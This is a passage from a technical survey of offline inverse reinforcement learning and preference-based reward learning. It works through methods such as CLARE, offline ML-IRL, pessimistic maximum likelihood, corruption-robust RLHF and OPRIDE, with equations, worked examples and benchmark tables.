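CLARE, which Yue and colleagues designed to reduce reward extrapolation error, uses both ideas. It takes $D_E$ recorded steps from an expert and a further set from other policies, which may be poor, for a total of $D$. After training an ensemble on all of them, it divides the recorded pairs at a threshold $\bar u$ that the user chooses. Let $N'$ be the number of pairs with uncertainty at or below the threshold, and $N''$ the number of expert pairs above it. CLARE gives each recorded pair a weight:

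$$\beta(s,a) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{N''D}{N'D_E} & \text{if } u(s,a)\le \bar u\\[2mm] -\dfrac{D}{D_E} & \text{for an expert pair with } u(s,a) > \bar u\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The weights define a target distribution, $d^T = \hat d_E + \beta\,d^D$, where $\hat d_E$ and $d^D$ are each pair's share of the expert data and of all the data. The target excludes uncertain expert pairs and spreads their combined share evenly over all the pairs that pass the threshold, expert or not. Suppose the dataset has 5,000 expert steps and 5,000 mediocre ones, of which 4,500 expert steps and 3,500 mediocre ones pass. The expert steps then make up 95.6% of the target and the mediocre ones 4.4%.

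CLARE then alternates between two updates. In the first, the policy improves inside the model against the current reward, with a bonus for randomness. An extra term keeps it close to the actions in part of the dataset. In the second, the reward moves in the direction that reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat d^\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{d^T}[r] + \psi(r)$$

where $\hat d^\pi$ is the policy's occupancy inside the model and $\psi$ is a regulariser that keeps rewards from growing without limit. This lowers the reward wherever rollouts go and raises it on the target data. If $\psi$ averages $r^2$ over the target, setting the derivative to zero gives

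$$r(s,a) = \frac12\left(1 - \frac{\hat d^\pi(s,a)}{d^T(s,a)}\right)$$

So the learned reward is a density-ratio penalty. It is 0.5 for a state-action pair that rollouts never visit and −1.5 for one they visit four times as often as the target does. For a pair outside the target, only the network limits how low the reward can go.

The weights come from a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the expert. For rewards between −1 and 1, with $J$ here meaning the average reward per discounted step,

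$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d^\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)\big] + 2\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat d^\pi,\hat d_E) + 2\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat d_E,d_E)$$

TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The three terms measure model error, departure from the demonstrations, and sampling error in the demonstrations. In a small environment, the first term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, like a visit-count penalty.

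The bound also shows when a policy should spend less time on an expert pair. Moving a small share $m$ of the policy's time to a pair where the model is more accurate adds at most $2m$ to the second term, so the move lowers the bound if it reduces the first term by more than $2m$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first term multiplies model error by 198, so a difference in total variation of about 0.01 between the pairs is enough. The same multiplier makes the bound uninformative for most real models, because two policies can't differ by more than 2 and an average model error of just over 0.01 already allows that much. The true error is also unknown, so the practical algorithm uses predicted spread and a threshold.

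### A conservative model first, then a reward

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, keep the penalty outside the reward. Their method, offline ML-IRL, has two stages. The first trains an ensemble on recorded transitions and fixes a penalty $u(s,a)$ for every pair, using the same predicted spread as CLARE. The second looks for reward parameters $\theta$ that make the expert's actions as probable as possible:

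$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that maximises $r_\theta - u$ plus a bonus for randomness inside the learned model. This nests one optimisation inside another, and the combined problem is generally not convex. To avoid solving the inner problem afresh for every $\theta$, the algorithm repeats three steps:

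1. Improve the policy slightly inside the model, using $r_\theta - u$.
2. Simulate a trajectory with this policy and draw one from the expert data.
3. Change $\theta$ to raise the reward along the expert's trajectory and lower it along the simulated one.

Their guarantee requires data only on the pairs that the expert visits. If the expert uses $|\Omega|$ pairs and $|S_E|$ states, a number of transitions of order

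$$\frac{\gamma^2\,C_v^2\,|\Omega|\,|S_E|}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{|\Omega|}{\delta}$$

spread across all those pairs brings the log-likelihood within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$. $C_v$ is a constant related to the size of the values. In CLARE's bound, by contrast, model error counts wherever the learned policy goes.

The guarantee is for likelihood. Zeng and colleagues extend it to behaviour by assuming that some $\theta$ reproduces the expert's policy exactly, and show that the learned policy is then close to the expert's. But $\pi_\theta$ is optimal for a penalised reward in an estimated model, whereas the expert acted in the real environment without a penalty. If the reward has limited flexibility, there may be no $\theta$ that compensates for these differences.

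### Benchmark scores

Both groups used D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs by simulated robots. Scores are total rewards per run. Yue and colleagues gave each method only 10,000 steps, about ten full-length runs. The table shows their results with half expert and half random data, then with expert data alone.

| Robot | CLARE, half random | Best rival, half random | CLARE, all expert | Expert data |
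|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,874 | 257 | 4,991 | 5,010 |
| Hopper | 1,892 | 524 | 2,605 | 3,603 |
| Ant | 1,960 | 1,000 | 3,940 | 5,173 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,114 | 124 | 4,975 | 10,749 |

CLARE's lead was largest with random data. With expert data alone, it nearly matched the expert on Walker2d, but it scored less than half as much as the expert on HalfCheetah and less than IQ-Learn, another method, on Hopper. In the test that Yue and colleagues report, a smaller threshold gave better scores. They found that the effect varied by task and recommend tuning the threshold, but an offline learner has no simulator in which to do that.

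Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 expert demonstrations and D4RL data of varying quality. They ran CLARE themselves. Behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning, used only the demonstrations.

| Robot, other data | Offline ML-IRL | CLARE | Behaviour cloning | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 2,453 | 3,015 | 2,801 | 3,512 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 7,641 | 841 | 4,472 | 12,175 |
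| Walker2d, medium | 3,989 | 237 | 2,329 | 5,384 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 3,347 | 3,350 | 2,801 | 3,512 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 11,231 | 623 | 4,472 | 12,175 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 4,201 | 960 | 2,329 | 5,384 |

"Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" data also include expert runs. Offline ML-IRL had the best score in all six comparisons on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but in none of the three on Hopper. These counts include a third type of data that the table leaves out.

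Yue and colleagues reported CLARE scores of 3,613 on Walker2d and 4,889 on HalfCheetah with 5,000 expert and 5,000 medium steps, while Zeng and colleagues reported 237 and 841. Zeng and colleagues explain that CLARE imitates the whole mixture when other data greatly outnumber the demonstrations. But under CLARE's published weights, the other data's share of the target cannot exceed the fraction of expert pairs that fail the threshold. So this explanation holds only if many expert pairs failed, or if the term tying the policy to recorded actions pulled it towards the mediocre ones. The choice of threshold could matter as much as the amount of data.

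Yue and colleagues also tested a simpler combination, which uses COMBO, a pessimistic reinforcement learning algorithm, to optimise the policy inside maximum-entropy IRL. The combination scored no higher than 114 on any task. This failure doesn't show that pessimism has to be built into the reward, because Offline ML-IRL has a similar structure, with MOPO in place of COMBO, and works well with more data.

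### Using pessimism to reduce exploration

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses pessimism to reduce the number of trials needed in the real environment. Its hybrid method starts with a pool of expert data. In each round, an offline algorithm trains a policy on the pool under the current reward, the policy acts in the environment, and the method adds the new experience to the pool. The method then updates the reward to favour the expert over all the policies so far.

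Wu and colleagues' motivating example is a tree like the one Jiang and Xie use, with two branches at every step and an expert who always goes left. A candidate reward may wrongly favour any of the endings, and an ordinary learner must search the tree to find the favoured one. An offline algorithm assigns the unseen right turn the lowest possible value, so its policy goes left without searching. Wu and colleagues conclude that the value function should be pessimistic rather than the reward, because a learner with a pessimistic reward would still have to discover that every other branch is bad. This objection is weaker against CLARE, which explores inside a model, where the search takes only computing time.

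The measure was how many rounds each method took to reach 90% of expert performance and stay there for five rounds. The baseline used soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, and also had expert data in its pool.

| Robot | Baseline | Four offline algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 148 | 25 to 141 |
| HalfCheetah | 92 | 12 to 180 |
| Walker2d | 597 | 6 to 107 |
| Ant | 113 | 16 to 52 |

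The offline algorithms were faster in 14 of 16 comparisons, and both exceptions were on HalfCheetah. In a maze task, the hybrid method with conservative Q-learning reached 97% of expert performance, compared with 74% for behaviour cloning and 21% for the baseline. These results concern efficient exploration rather than learning from a fixed dataset. Wu and colleagues caution that staying near the expert may be wrong when the learner can't reproduce the expert's behaviour and needs another way to reach the same goal.

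### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

Disagreement between ensemble members does not reveal errors they all share. Five networks trained on the single lucky ferry crossing could all predict a safe arrival with little spread, so the penalty would be close to zero. The visit-count penalty for the same crossing was 29.3, which was enough to rule out the ferry.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found that disagreement ranks a model's errors well only near the training data. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) quotes the figures for one of the models. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when a task policy chose the actions and 0.027 when the actions were random, which is the case where a penalty for rare pairs has to work.

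Khan and Šiljak's experiment used a simulated robot that pushes a block, with three networks predicting how features of the camera image would change. For predictions one step ahead under familiar conditions, the networks' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the physical error, but over a long imagined rollout this fell to near chance. Making the floor slippery raised physical error to 2.79 times its previous level but lowered disagreement to 0.77 times. A change of lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The networks received the robot arm's velocity directly and did not account for how the block responded to a push, so none of them detected the change in friction. Khan and Šiljak therefore expect that a more diverse ensemble would not help.

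Their models take images as input, whereas the D4RL robot tasks use joint positions and speeds, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Offline ML-IRL is more exposed to the effect than CLARE because it applies its penalty along imagined rollouts, while CLARE computes uncertainty only for recorded state-action pairs and penalises rollouts by density.

### How the penalty distorts the recovered reward

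A learned reward should describe what the expert wants, but in both methods it also depends on how well the model had learned the environment. CLARE's reward is low both where the expert chose not to go and where the ensemble was uncertain, and the reward alone doesn't show which is the cause. Yue and colleagues present this as an advantage. In the real simulator, a policy trained on the learned reward performed more steadily than one trained on the true reward, which they attribute to the caution built into the learned reward.

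In offline ML-IRL the distortion runs the other way, because the fitted reward has to cancel the penalty. Suppose an expert takes the shortcut on 27% of trips. If choices follow the softmax rule, the main road is better by 1. Now suppose the shortcut is thinly covered and has a penalty of 2, while the main road has none. To reproduce the 27%, the fit needs

$$\big(r(\text{shortcut}) - 2\big) - r(\text{main road}) = -1$$

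so the recovered reward puts the shortcut ahead by 1. As long as the same penalty applies, the policy is correct. If someone later uses this reward with better data and a smaller penalty, the policy will favour the wrong road.

Zeng and colleagues tested their learned reward on different data. They learned it from the medium-expert dataset, used it to label transitions in another dataset, and trained a policy on the labeled transitions with MOPO. The scores were similar to those from running the whole method on the second dataset. This is encouraging, although the robots and their physics stayed the same.

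### Transfer to a new environment

Transferring a reward to an environment with different dynamics is harder, even without a penalty, because feasible rewards can lead to different behaviour there. Earlier theory showed that learning from two experts with the same reward but sufficiently different dynamics guarantees transfer if the learner knows their policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this condition does not guarantee transfer when the learner has only demonstrations. They replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how much the two sets of dynamics differ.

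A penalty adds a further difficulty because it reflects gaps in data from the old environment. *MOBODY* (2025) reports a related problem in offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards. Methods that adjust rewards for the difference between two environments failed when the difference was large, because they kept the policy where the environments were similar and away from high rewards elsewhere. One such adjustment can become undefined when the two environments' transitions barely overlap, a common problem with density ratios. *ConTraIRL* (2026) transfers rewards to new combinations of dynamics and goals, but it needs 20% of the states in one expert trajectory from the target.

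### Alternatives from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly criticize the learned model itself. In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) point out that the data needed to estimate transitions grows exponentially with the number of state variables. They also note that offline ML-IRL is guaranteed to find the best reward only when the reward is linear in its parameters, and that CLARE matches occupancies without fitting the Bellman equation, which links each value to the reward and the values that follow.

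Their alternative learns the value function $Q$ directly from the expert's choices. The choices determine only differences in $Q$ between actions in the same state, so the method needs one "anchor" action in each state whose reward is already known to fix the overall level. A second network estimates the average value of the next state, and subtracting its discounted output from $Q$ gives the reward. The method needs no transition model, but it determines rewards only for state-action pairs that the expert's data cover. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, calls the penalty in offline ML-IRL "genuinely useful" for unvisited states and suggests it could be added to any of these methods, including this one.

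BiCQL-ML also uses no model of the environment. It learns a conservative $Q$, then fits the reward to the difference between $Q$ and the discounted value of the next state. $Q$ already contains the penalty, so the reward does too, as in CLARE. With one expert trajectory, BiCQL-ML beat behaviour cloning and two other imitation methods on three of four robots, but the paper includes no comparison with CLARE or offline ML-IRL. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) also uses D4RL and a single expert trajectory, but neither method is among its named baselines. These later tests therefore don't explain the large discrepancy in CLARE's scores.

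Newer methods have also outperformed MOPO, the pessimistic algorithm used in offline ML-IRL. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) compares methods on tasks with observed rewards. On a low-quality Hopper dataset, MOPO scored 6.2, the best penalised method scored 30.7, and the paper's own method, which has no explicit penalty, scored 30.3. On the corresponding HalfCheetah dataset, the scores were 40.1, 58.5 and 53.1, respectively.

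## Penalties on rewards learned from comparisons

Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so how often an option appears is a poor guide to how well the data determine its reward. A penalty for sparse coverage has to depend on which differences the comparisons reveal. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs such a penalty for rewards that are linear in known features.

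### A confidence region around the fitted reward

Suppose a feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ of $d$ numbers describes each prompt $x$ and response $y$. For a language model, these could be the outputs of its second-to-last layer. The reward is $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length at most $B$. Pessimistic maximum likelihood starts with the usual Bradley–Terry fit, $\hat\theta$. It then measures coverage by the covariance of the feature differences in the $n$ comparisons:

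$$\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top, \qquad z_i = \phi(x_i,y_i)-\phi(x_i,y_i')$$

Here $y_i$ and $y_i'$ are the two responses in comparison $i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true $\theta$ lies in the ellipsoid

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\theta-\hat\theta)\le f^2, \qquad f = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve $\sigma$ over the permitted range of reward differences. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that annotators often compared and long in directions they rarely compared. The small number $\lambda$ keeps it finite where there are no data at all.

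The learner scores each policy by the worst $\theta$ in the ellipsoid. Let $u$ be the policy's average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector $v$. Writing $M = \Sigma+\lambda I$ and $w = M^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta)$ turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius $f$, and

$$\theta^\top u = \hat\theta^\top u + w^\top M^{-1/2}u \;\ge\; \hat\theta^\top u - f\,\lVert M^{-1/2}u\rVert$$

The two sides are equal when $w$ points in the opposite direction to $M^{-1/2}u$. The worst case is therefore the best guess minus a penalty. This penalty is large when the policy differs from the reference in a rarely compared direction.

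With a single prompt and a separate reward for each response, this penalty is proportional to the square root of the electrical resistance between a response and the reference, provided that $\lambda$ is close to zero and the reference is one of the responses. The error bound of Han and colleagues has the same form. When annotators compare every response only with the reference, the penalty for a response with $m$ comparisons is proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, like a visit-count penalty.

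With many prompts, the penalty applies to the policy's features averaged over all prompts, rather than to each prompt separately. If a policy's answers are longer than the reference's on half the prompts and shorter by the same amount on the other half, an error in the estimated reward for length cancels out, and the policy receives no penalty for it.

By the same argument as for observed rewards, the chosen policy falls short of any other policy by at most $2f\lVert M^{-1/2}u\rVert$, where $u$ is the other policy's vector. Zhu and colleagues prove that for large enough $n$, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same level of coverage.

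The factor $\gamma$ can make the bound very large, because each comparison gives little information about the size of the difference in reward when one option nearly always wins. Raising the largest permitted difference from 1 to 5 multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 870.

The method also handles rankings of several answers by computing the covariance over all pairs in each ranking. The learner can fit the rankings directly or split them into pairs and treat each pair as a separate comparison. Both approaches work with the penalty, but the direct fit uses large datasets more efficiently. In simulations, its advantage was larger for rankings of nine answers than for rankings of four.

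### How one lucky win defeats plain maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues use an example with four actions to show what goes wrong without the penalty. Annotators compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ in all but one of the comparisons, and $a_2$ with $a_3$ in the remaining one. The reward of $a_2$ is 1 lower than that of $a_3$, but $a_2$ still has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. The table shows typical results when $a_2$ wins, for 1,000 comparisons, $B = 2$ and a reference vector of zero. The table omits a third feature that is zero for every action.

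| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | $\lVert M^{-1/2}u\rVert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 31.6 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 31.6 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Plain maximum likelihood picks $a_1$ and loses 1. The expected loss stays above 0.1 for any $n$, because more data of this kind still includes only one comparison involving $a_3$. With the penalty, any $f$ above 0.05 makes the penalized values of $a_1$ and $a_2$ negative, so the learner picks $a_3$ or $a_4$ and loses at most 0.1. As $n$ grows, $f$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ while the norm for $a_1$ grows like $\sqrt n$, so the penalty on $a_1$ doesn't go to zero.

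The best action, $a_4$, was never visited, yet its coverage is almost perfect because it differs from $a_3$ only in the feature that distinguishes $a_1$ from $a_2$, and annotators tested that feature 999 times. A penalty based on how often each action appears would have ruled out $a_4$.

In simulations of this example, as the number of comparisons increased from 10 to 500, the error of the fitted $\theta$ along the compared directions fell steadily, but the policy based on this estimate remained poor. The pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero.

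### Why the penalty needs a reference

Suppose two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparisons between them give information only about the second coefficient, because the first feature cancels. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and no reference vector, the norms are 10.05 and 10, and both grow without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. The large norms come from uncertainty about the first coefficient, which doesn't affect the choice. If the second action's feature vector is the reference, the norms are 1 and 0. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference, so that the data cover more of the differences from it.

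In *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues study datasets with a numerical score for each of several responses to a prompt, and ask whether a learner should fit the scores or the differences between them. Fitting differences removes any disturbance that affects all responses to a prompt equally, such as an unusually strict grader, but it can also discard most of the signal. Suppose the reward depends on one feature, which is 1.0 for one response to each prompt and 1.1 for the other, and each score has independent noise with standard deviation 1. Estimating the feature's coefficient to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about 45 prompts using scores and 20,000 using differences. Lee and colleagues prove guarantees for both approaches and conclude that neither is always better for linear rewards. When people only compare responses, the learner can't fit scores, so it matters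 that the two responses in each pair differ in the features that a new policy would change.

### Whole trajectories and general rewards

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption of linear rewards. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, allows any class of reward functions defined on whole trajectories. Its confidence set $\mathcal R$ contains every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood comes within a fixed margin of the best. The algorithm then chooses

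$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\big(J(\pi;r) - J(\mu;r)\big)$$

where $J$ is the expected reward of a trajectory and $\mu$ is a reference policy. Solving this exactly is computationally hard in general.

A small example shows why the algorithm subtracts the reference policy's value. Suppose two reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, and the reference policy always produces trajectory B.

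| Trajectory | First reward | Second reward | Lowest reward | Lowest advantage over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4 | −1 |

A is the cautious choice because it beats B by 1 under both reward functions, while C may be worse than B. C has the highest minimum reward, but that minimum depends on the overall level of each function, which is arbitrary because comparisons can't determine it.

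The subtraction also provides a safeguard that doesn't depend on coverage. If the true reward $r^\star$ is in $\mathcal R$, then

$$J(\hat\pi;r^\star)-J(\mu;r^\star)\;\ge\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big(J(\hat\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)\big)\;\ge\;0$$

The last step holds because the algorithm could have chosen $\mu$ itself, which scores zero. If $\mu$ is one of the policies that produced the data, the learned policy is at least as good as $\mu$. When the learner has to estimate $\mu$'s value from samples, a small error remains.

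To compare $\hat\pi$ with a better policy $\pi$, Zhan and colleagues need a measure of coverage. Let $e_r(\tau,\tau')$ be the error that a candidate reward $r$ makes in the difference between trajectories $\tau$ and $\tau'$. Their coefficient is

$$C_r = \max\left\{0,\;\sup_r \frac{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi,\,\tau'\sim\mu}\,[e_r(\tau,\tau')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\,[e_r(\tau,\tau')^2]}}\right\}$$

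It is small if every candidate that predicts the recorded differences accurately also predicts the difference between $\pi$ and $\mu$. The loss relative to $\pi$ is at most a constant times

$$C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}}$$

for $N$ comparisons, where $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class and $\kappa$ is $1/\gamma$ for whole trajectories. Long trajectories make $\kappa$ enormous. If 20 trips can each earn between 0 and 1, totals can differ by 20, and $\kappa$ is almost 500 million.

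### Coverage of steps and coverage of trajectories

Good coverage of every step does not guarantee good coverage of trajectories. Suppose a driver chooses between two roads at random on each of the delivery cart's 20 trips. The main-road policy then has a concentrability coefficient of 2 at every step. But its per-trajectory coefficient is $2^{20}$, about a million, because only one trajectory in $2^{20}$ uses the main road on every trip.

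How much this matters depends on the reward class. If the reward can assign any value to any trajectory, $C_r^2$ can be as large as the per-trajectory coefficient, and Zhan and colleagues prove that dependence on this coefficient is unavoidable in general. If the learner knows that a trajectory's reward is the sum of its trips' rewards, and uses the driver as the reference, $C_r^2$ is only 10, because the learner can infer the value of each road from the many mixed trajectories.

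Even with summed rewards, step-by-step coverage can be useless. Suppose the cart makes two trips, out and back, and the driver always takes the shortcut on exactly one of them. Each road accounts for half the data on each trip, so the main-road policy again has a coefficient of 2. But every comparison between different trajectories is between shortcut-then-main and main-then-shortcut. These comparisons can show whether the shortcut is worse on the way out than on the way back, but not whether it is worse than the main road. Rewards that put the main road ahead by 0.2 on both trips fit the comparisons exactly as well as rewards that put it behind by 0.2 on both.

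Zhan and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, in which the loss stays above a fixed level no matter how many comparisons the learner has. A guarantee that depends only on the state-action coefficient, such as Ren and Xie's, therefore needs an assumption that rules out such data. In this example, it would be enough to assume that the driver chooses the second road independently of the first, since some trajectories would then use the same road twice.

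Learning the environment is easier than learning the reward, because each trajectory records the state that followed every action. When transition probabilities are unknown, Zhan and colleagues add a second confidence set for them and take the worst case over both sets. This part of the guarantee requires coverage only of individual steps, and trajectories that lost their comparisons are as informative as those that won.

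Comparing single actions avoids the problem with trajectories. An annotator who sees two actions in the same state prefers the one with the higher long-term value, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. The relevant range is the value lost by one wrong action, which is often far less than the range of whole-trajectory rewards, so $\kappa$ is smaller. A penalty is harder to add here, though. As Zhu and colleagues explain, the answers give a confidence region for action values under optimal behaviour, but a pessimistic learner needs one for the values under every policy it might choose. Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee without a penalty by assuming that near-ties between the best action and others are rare. The data must cover the states and actions of the best policy. For the other action in each pair, it is enough to draw from all available actions, which whoever collects the data can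 arrange.

Zhu and colleagues also apply their penalty to maximum-entropy IRL by treating each demonstration as a choice from all possible trajectories. In their bound, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the number of possible trajectories. For a cart that makes ten trips from a fixed start, that square is about a million. They suggest that splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons could reduce the number needed.

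### When pessimism reinforces an error

Kim and colleagues give an example in which both plain and pessimistic maximum likelihood choose the wrong action. There are three actions, each with its own reward, and the true order from best to worst is $a_3$, $a_2$, $a_1$. Annotators always prefer the better action. Suppose they compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ 990 times and $a_2$ with $a_3$ 10 times. The learner requires the three rewards to add up to zero and the vector $\theta$ to have length at most 1. It maximises

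$$990\ln\sigma(\theta_2-\theta_1) + 10\ln\sigma(\theta_3-\theta_2)$$

The cap stops both differences from growing without bound. Under it, making one larger limits the other, and the 990 comparisons outweigh the 10. The table also shows the penalty norms for $\lambda = 0.1$ and a reference vector of zero, and the resulting scores for $f = 1$.

| Action | Comparisons | Fitted reward | Penalty norm | Pessimistic score |
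|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 990 | −0.72 | 2.2 | −3.0 |
| $a_2$ | 1,000 | 0.69 | 2.2 | −1.5 |
| $a_3$ | 10 | 0.02 | 3.0 | −3.0 |

The plain fit puts $a_2$ ahead of the best action by 0.67, and the penalty widens this lead to about 1.5. In this example $a_3$ has the larger norm for every positive $\lambda$, so no choice of $\lambda$ or $f$ corrects the ranking.

These annotators violate the assumption that the true parameters lie inside the cap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an option that always wins has an infinite advantage, so no finite $\theta$ describes them. Less consistent answers can also violate the assumption. With a cap of 1, two rewards can differ by at most $\sqrt2$, which corresponds to a win rate of 80%, so the capped model can't represent any pair on which people agree more often than that.

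The failure persists with more data, although ten comparisons of $a_3$ are so few that a cautious learner might reasonably avoid it for that reason alone. The fit depends only on proportions, so raising the counts to 990,000 and 10,000 would give the same rewards. If the answers had followed the model with parameters inside the cap, the fitted rewards would have approached the true ones as the data grew.

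With a cap above about 3.7, the plain fit correctly ranks $a_3$ first. The pessimistic choice may still be wrong, because $f$ grows with $B$ and $a_3$ has the larger penalty. If $a_3$ were the reference, its penalty would be zero and the norm for $a_2$ would be 3.6, so the learner would pick $a_3$ for any $f$ above about 0.18. But nothing in the data suggests this reference, and the advice to use the most common option would select $a_2$. Kim and colleagues' linear program ranks the actions correctly, because it treats each answer as a constraint instead of adding up likelihoods.

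### Corrupted answers

Rare comparisons are also easy to tamper with. In the three-action dataset, an attacker who controls 1% of the records can reverse all the evidence about $a_3$. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can inspect the data and change a share $\varepsilon$ of the records in any way, including both the trajectories' features and the answers.

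Their approach first rescales the feature differences with a robust estimate of their covariance and filters out suspicious ones, to limit the effect of altered features. It then fits the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, alternating between selecting the $1-\varepsilon$ share of records that the current reward fits best and refitting the reward to them. An offline learning algorithm that tolerates corruption then chooses the policy. Where coverage is uneven, the approach also builds a confidence set around the fitted reward and looks for the policy that performs best under the least favorable reward in that set.

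The guaranteed loss depends on the coverage assumption. The last column shows how much this loss falls, ignoring constants, when the corrupted share of the data drops from 1% to 0.01%.

| Coverage assumption | Growth of loss with $\varepsilon$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Even coverage of all directions | slightly slower than $\varepsilon$ | about 40 times |
| Low relative condition number | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for small $\varepsilon$ | about 3 times |
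| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 10 times |

The relative condition number measures how well the data cover a target policy, and requiring it to be low is much weaker than requiring even coverage. The method for this case is mainly of theoretical interest because, with ten features and 1% corruption, its bound on how many times it must run the offline learning algorithm is around $10^{11}$, before counting the length of the task. The method for a bounded coverage ratio needs far fewer runs because it also computes the direction in which to adjust the reward. In all three cases the bound on the loss depends on the share of corrupted records, so collecting more data with the same share corrupted does not bring it to zero.

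Trimming can conflict with protecting rare pairs. The three-action fit assigns a probability of 0.80 to each comparison of $a_1$ with $a_2$, but only 0.34 to each comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$, so a learner that discards the worst-fitting 1% will remove exactly the ten correct answers that show $a_3$ is best. The guarantee for even coverage doesn't rule this out, because its bound is inversely proportional to a coverage constant, which is small for such an uneven dataset.

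### Choosing which stored pairs to have judged

Sometimes the trajectories are fixed but nobody has compared them yet, so the learner can choose where to spend a limited number of judgements. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, train several reward networks on resampled versions of the answers so far, and a value function $V_i$ for each of them. The next question for the annotator is the stored pair of trajectories that maximises

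$$\big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\big|$$

Suppose one value function gives the two trajectories 8 and 3, and another gives them 4 and 7. The expression equals 8, and an answer would help decide between the functions. If the second function gave 5 and 0 instead, the expression would be zero. The functions would then disagree only about the overall level, which a comparison could not settle. Using values instead of rewards directs questions towards disagreements that could change the choice of policy, and away from details of states that no good policy would visit.

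After the last answer, OPRIDE adds a form of pessimism by replacing the discount factor $\gamma$ with a smaller one, $\gamma_{\text{small}}$, where the value estimates vary most. This lowers the value estimate by $(\gamma-\gamma_{\text{small}})$ times the estimated value of the next state. If the next state's value is 20, reducing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers its discounted value from 18 to 14. Unlike a confidence bound, this penalty depends on the absolute level of the learned rewards, which comparisons of equally long segments don't determine. Its size therefore depends partly on the output range chosen for the reward network, and it would become a bonus if the values were negative.

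Yang and colleagues gave each method ten comparisons per task, on robot manipulation (Meta-World) and maze navigation (AntMaze) tasks. Every method then used the same offline learning algorithm. The table shows the reported average scores.

| Method | Meta-World, 10 tasks | AntMaze, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OPRIDE | 65.3 | 56.8 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning | 57.0 | 52.8 |
| Preference Transformer | 31.4 | 50.4 |
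| OPRL, which asks where reward networks disagree | 30.4 | 27.1 |

OPRIDE had the best score on eight of the ten manipulation tasks but only three of the six mazes. Further tests on seven manipulation tasks separated the effects of its variable discount and its rule for choosing questions. With the variable discount, the average score was 58 when questions were chosen at random, 57 when they were chosen by disagreement between rewards, and 83 with OPRIDE's own rule. Most of the gain came from two tasks, and on one of them the score rose from 14 to 79. PDS, a method that subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the learned reward, averaged 47 with random questions, about the same as the Preference Transformer's 46.

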